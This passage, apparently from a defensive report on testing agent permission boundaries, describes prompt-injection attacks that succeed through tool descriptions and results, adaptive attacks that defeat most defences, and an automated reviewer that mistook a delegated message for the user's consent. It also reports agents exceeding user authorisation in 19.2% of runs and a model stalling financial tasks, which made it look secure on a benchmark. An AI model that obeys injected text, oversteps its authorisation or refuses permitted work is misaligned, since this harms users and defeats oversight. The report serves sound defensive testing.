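That is one prompt every 3 minutes and 45 seconds over an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds each, the prompts would take 64 minutes a day. If one prompt in 10,000 came from an attack, the team would see an attack about once every 78 working days, and few people would still be reading carefully after approving thousands of harmless requests.

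The team can reduce the number of approval prompts and still protect the actions that matter most. If only 20 of the 200 actions are consequential, asking about those alone leaves about 13 prompts a day. If the team also splits the work into shorter runs that read 5 texts instead of 20, the share of tainted contexts falls to 23% and the daily prompts to between four and five. At that rate, an approver has time to open the source and check it.

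A support agent's context is never clean, so these savings don't help it, and all of its refunds would need approval. For such work, the company should turn common decisions into standing rules, such as allowing refunds up to $50 to the original card, with a daily limit for each customer. People would then review only the refunds outside the rules.

Another way to reduce prompts is to have software review them first. Copilot CLI's Assisted Permissions settles routine requests automatically and asks the user about the rest. It always requires confirmation for certain actions it detects, such as installing a key that lets someone log in to a server. This could save users a lot of attention, but an automatic reviewer that reads text from the run can be fooled, as happened when Codex's reviewer mistook a delegated message for the user's consent. Always sending a fixed list of actions to a person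 limits the damage if the software identifies those actions from the call itself and not from the agent's description of it.

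## Testing whether the boundary holds

A company has to test its labels, policies and approval rules, because they can look right and still let a low-access person's text cause a payment. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt separate three questions that need different tests.

| Question | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist attacks? | An injection benchmark | Whether anything would stop the action if the model gave in |
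| Does the enforcement rule hold whatever the model does? | An exhaustive check of a simplified description of the defence | Whether the installed software matches the description |
| Do the permissions say what the organisation means? | An audit of the permissions | Whether the records of who influenced an action are complete |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, even a perfect rule will enforce a mistaken permission.

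### What an injection benchmark measures

When an attack in a benchmark such as AgentDojo fails, the score doesn't show whether a defence blocked the action or the model never attempted it.

An agent that does nothing looks secure when tested. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found an example with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Render Before Reading*. Under the default instructions, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the logs often showed the model putting off financial actions because the request lacked details. When the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act, at least one of seven fixed attack texts worked in 1.5% of tests. A larger pool of attacks, developed by programs and hired experts, worked in 97.6% of the banking tests.

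Conflux's own AgentDojo runs are an extreme case, because they were read-only and gave it nothing to block.

Results also depend on where the attacker's text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that put identical text in either a tool's results or its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through results and 6.8% through descriptions. For 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models tested, which model was more secure depended on where the text appeared, so a company that tests only one location could choose the less secure model.

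Some benchmarks also contain scoring errors. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that Agent Security Bench gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents had not selected them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. Letting agents choose their own tools cut the attack success rate from 74% to 9%. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrote information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attacker's instructions.

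Many defences that did well against fixed attacks have failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Benchmarks can still help a company compare models and estimate how often its other controls will have to stop an action.

### Trying every action in a simplified description

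Testers can leave out the language model to check whether a rule holds regardless of what the model does. SLED, an evaluator by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, works on a finite description of a defence, which lists the principals, permissions, data and tools and defines what each step changes. SLED tries every action that the description allows, including ones no real model would propose. It applies the defence to each action and looks for a sequence of actions that breaks a stated property, such as "no action escalates privilege".

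Suppose the invented company's finance assistant is working for the finance director and has five moves: read the director's page, read an intern's page, edit the wiki, file a ticket or pay. There are 5³ = 125 sequences of three moves, and in 13 of them the assistant pays after reading the intern's page. If the defence checks only the director's rights, the search will find a violation in two moves: read the intern's page, then pay. The intersection rule blocks that payment in all 13 sequences.

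SLED can report four outcomes:

- It found a sequence that breaks the property.
- It searched every reachable state and found no violation.
- It found no violation within a set limit.
- It could not evaluate the description.

A bounded result covers only behaviour within a set limit, so a three-move search can't detect a fault that first appears on the fourth move. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no finite number of external observations can rule out later faults. Two defences might behave identically in every observed interaction and differ afterwards, so an evaluator who sees only those interactions must give both the same verdict, even if only one is safe. A stronger conclusion requires a description of the defence that also determines its later behaviour, and it depends on that description being correct.

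Exhaustive searches quickly become too large. The assistant's five possible moves give about 9.8 million ten-move sequences and about 95 trillion 20-move sequences. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested 12 generated environments. Searches to depth three finished within an hour in only three of them, and no search of those three finished at depth four. One unfinished search covered only three principals, nine inputs and three actions, but had already produced 240 million complete sequences.

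The description must also include what other agents will do later. In a test of 20 tasks, 12 depended on code that a nested agent would run. Without that code, SLED had to treat all 12 as possible violations. With it, SLED found that seven were safe and five had an unsafe branch, caused by a bug the researchers had planted.

### Weakening a rule on purpose

SLED-V, a companion tool, can examine the defence's rules directly because they are written as data that automated solvers can analyse. It returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and never counts "unknown" as safe.

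Even a "safe" verdict can be trivially true. If the description of the system omits payments, "no unauthorised payment occurs" is true whatever the rules say, much as an agent that attempts nothing passes a benchmark. This is a common mistake in formal verification. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites experience at IBM, where typically 20% of the properties in a first round of hardware checks were trivially true, and each pointed to a real problem.

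SLED-V therefore weakens one rule at a time and checks the property again:

| Before weakening | After weakening | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Fails for at least one weakened rule | Checked |
| Holds | Still holds for every weakened rule | Checked by construction |
| Fails | Not relevant | Violated at baseline |

In the finance assistant example, removing the requirement that the intern have permission brings back the 13 bad sequences, so the property depends on that rule. If a property still holds after every such weakening, it follows from how the description was written, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not count it as evidence that the defence works.

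Weakening one rule at a time can miss the value of overlapping rules. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a system that sends several requests. Each request contributes to making a property true, but the property stays true if any one of them is removed. Similarly, if two rules each block a payment, weakening either one alone leaves the payment blocked, so testers should also weaken them together.

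The SLED-V results for Conflux cover only a reference description with one principal, one action and one permission. They show that the rule allows and blocks correctly in that case, but not that it would do so with many people and documents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also have no proof that Conflux's software behaves like the description.

### Auditing the permissions

Enforcement software can't apply a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges about its own formally verified policy system. An audit looks for missing rules by comparing the permissions with what the people responsible intend.

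For each consequential action, the auditor can ask its owner who should be able to cause it, and under what limits, before showing them the current permissions. If the finance director names two people and the system lists three, either the third permission is a mistake or the director forgot someone. If the director names someone the system doesn't list, the agent may be refusing legitimate work.

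Testers should take the expected answers for any live test from the agreed list. If they copy those answers from the access-control system instead, a wrong permission will pass every test.

### Testing a live system

A live test checks the installed software, including parts that a simplified description leaves out. It has seven steps:

1. **Copy the system and replace its effects.** Keep the same models, instructions, tools and policies, but use dummy secrets. Where a payment, merge or message would take place, put a recorder that logs the call and does nothing else. It should sit behind every check, so that it logs only calls that got through.
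2. **Create an account at each access level.** The invented company needs a customer, an intern, an engineer and a finance director.
3. **Plant marked text in every source each account can write to.** Each text has a unique code and tries to cause an action that its author may not cause. Some texts should give an instruction, and others should only state a false fact, such as a test account number.
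4. **Run ordinary tasks that lead the agents to the text.** Include scheduled jobs, and tasks that use stored memories in a later session, when labels may have disappeared.
5. **Repeat each test with a permitted author.** Keep the words the same and change only who wrote them.
6. **Force the forbidden call.** Replace the model with a script that reads the text and then proposes the call. This tests the checks even if the model would have resisted.
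7. **Compare the log with the agreed list.** The testers know who wrote each text, so they don't have to rely on the system's own records of authorship.

The invented company forbids 9 pairs of principal and action. Customers can write only tickets, while the other principals can write tickets and wiki pages, so there are 14 combinations of author, source and forbidden action. Testing each combination with an instruction and with a false fact makes 28 tests, and repeating them with permitted authors makes 56.

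The code can trace text to an action only if the agent copied it. To detect other influence, testers can run the task several times with the text and several times with neutral text in its place. If the assistant pays in nine runs out of ten with the intern's text and in one out of ten with the neutral text, the intern's text probably influenced the payment.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 135 pairs of scenarios like those in step 5. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one detail, such as who wrote a document or what the user may do. A model passes only if it acts in one case and not in the other, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Under the benchmark's expected answers, a verified colleague may give the agent a task, whereas the intersection rule would also require that colleague to have permission for the action. A company therefore has to write its own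 expected answers.

The tests should include ordinary use, with no attacker. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) left forbidden actions technically possible and recorded whether agents took them. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Exceeding a request is not always privilege amplification, but testers can use the same log to detect both.

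### What to count

Four measures cover the main ways a boundary can fail or become too costly.

| Measure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified actions | Calls that reached a tool although someone who influenced them lacked permission | All such calls that the agent or script proposed |
| Wrongly refused tasks | Tasks that the agent did not finish although everyone involved had permission | All tasks where everyone involved had permission |
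| Approvals per task | Requests for a person's approval | All tasks |
| Unknown provenance | Consequential actions with at least one input whose author the system can't identify | All consequential actions proposed |

A company needs all four measures because improving one can make another worse. An agent that refuses everything has no amplified actions but many wrong refusals, and one that asks a person about everything may have few wrong refusals but far too many approvals. Actions of unknown provenance can be hidden among the refusals or among the allowed actions, because Conflux refuses them while a system that trusts unlabelled data lets them through.

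Testers should also record why each legitimate task failed. Siu and colleagues found that ten models passed 49% of SudoBench's pairs on average when they could see source labels and the user's permissions. A perfect block on unauthorised calls would raise this to only 63%, because in the remaining cases the model did not complete an authorised action. Better labels or permissions can make the checks block fewer legitimate calls, but they can't make a model attempt the task.

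Approvals need a separate test. Testers can mix some marked forbidden actions in with the usual requests and count how many of those actions people approve. If the person who approves an action lacks the authority to do so, the action should still count toward the amplified total.

### What zero failures can show

When Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against an adaptive attacker, it allowed none of 29 unauthorised calls. If each call had the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)²⁹. The highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

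(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 9.8%

The true rate could therefore be almost one in ten. Medical researchers use a quick approximation called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives as 3/n for n patients with no harmful events. It is meant for samples above 30, but it still gives 10.3% for 29. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 29 attempts is 14.7%.

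| Attempts with no failures | Highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A run tests the boundary only if it includes an attempt at a forbidden action. In ScopeGate's test, 11 of the 40 rounds contained no unauthorised call, so only 29 tested the boundary. Conflux's read-only runs contained no attempts at all, so they don't rule out the possibility that every attempt would succeed.

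The attempts must also be independent. If the invented company runs its 28 forbidden tests ten times each with no failures, the formula gives a limit of 1.1% for 280 attempts. But a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same scripted call every time, so the repeats add no information and the limit is still 10.1%. The ScopeGate attempts were not fully independent either, because a single attacking model chose them and learned the reason for each refusal.

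Test attacks must represent what real attackers would do. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attack program designed to learn from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence it had none. The paper does not treat these failures as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded. A limit based on planted tickets also provides little evidence about attacks through tool descriptions, and it stops applying when the company changes a model, tool or permission that could affect the result.
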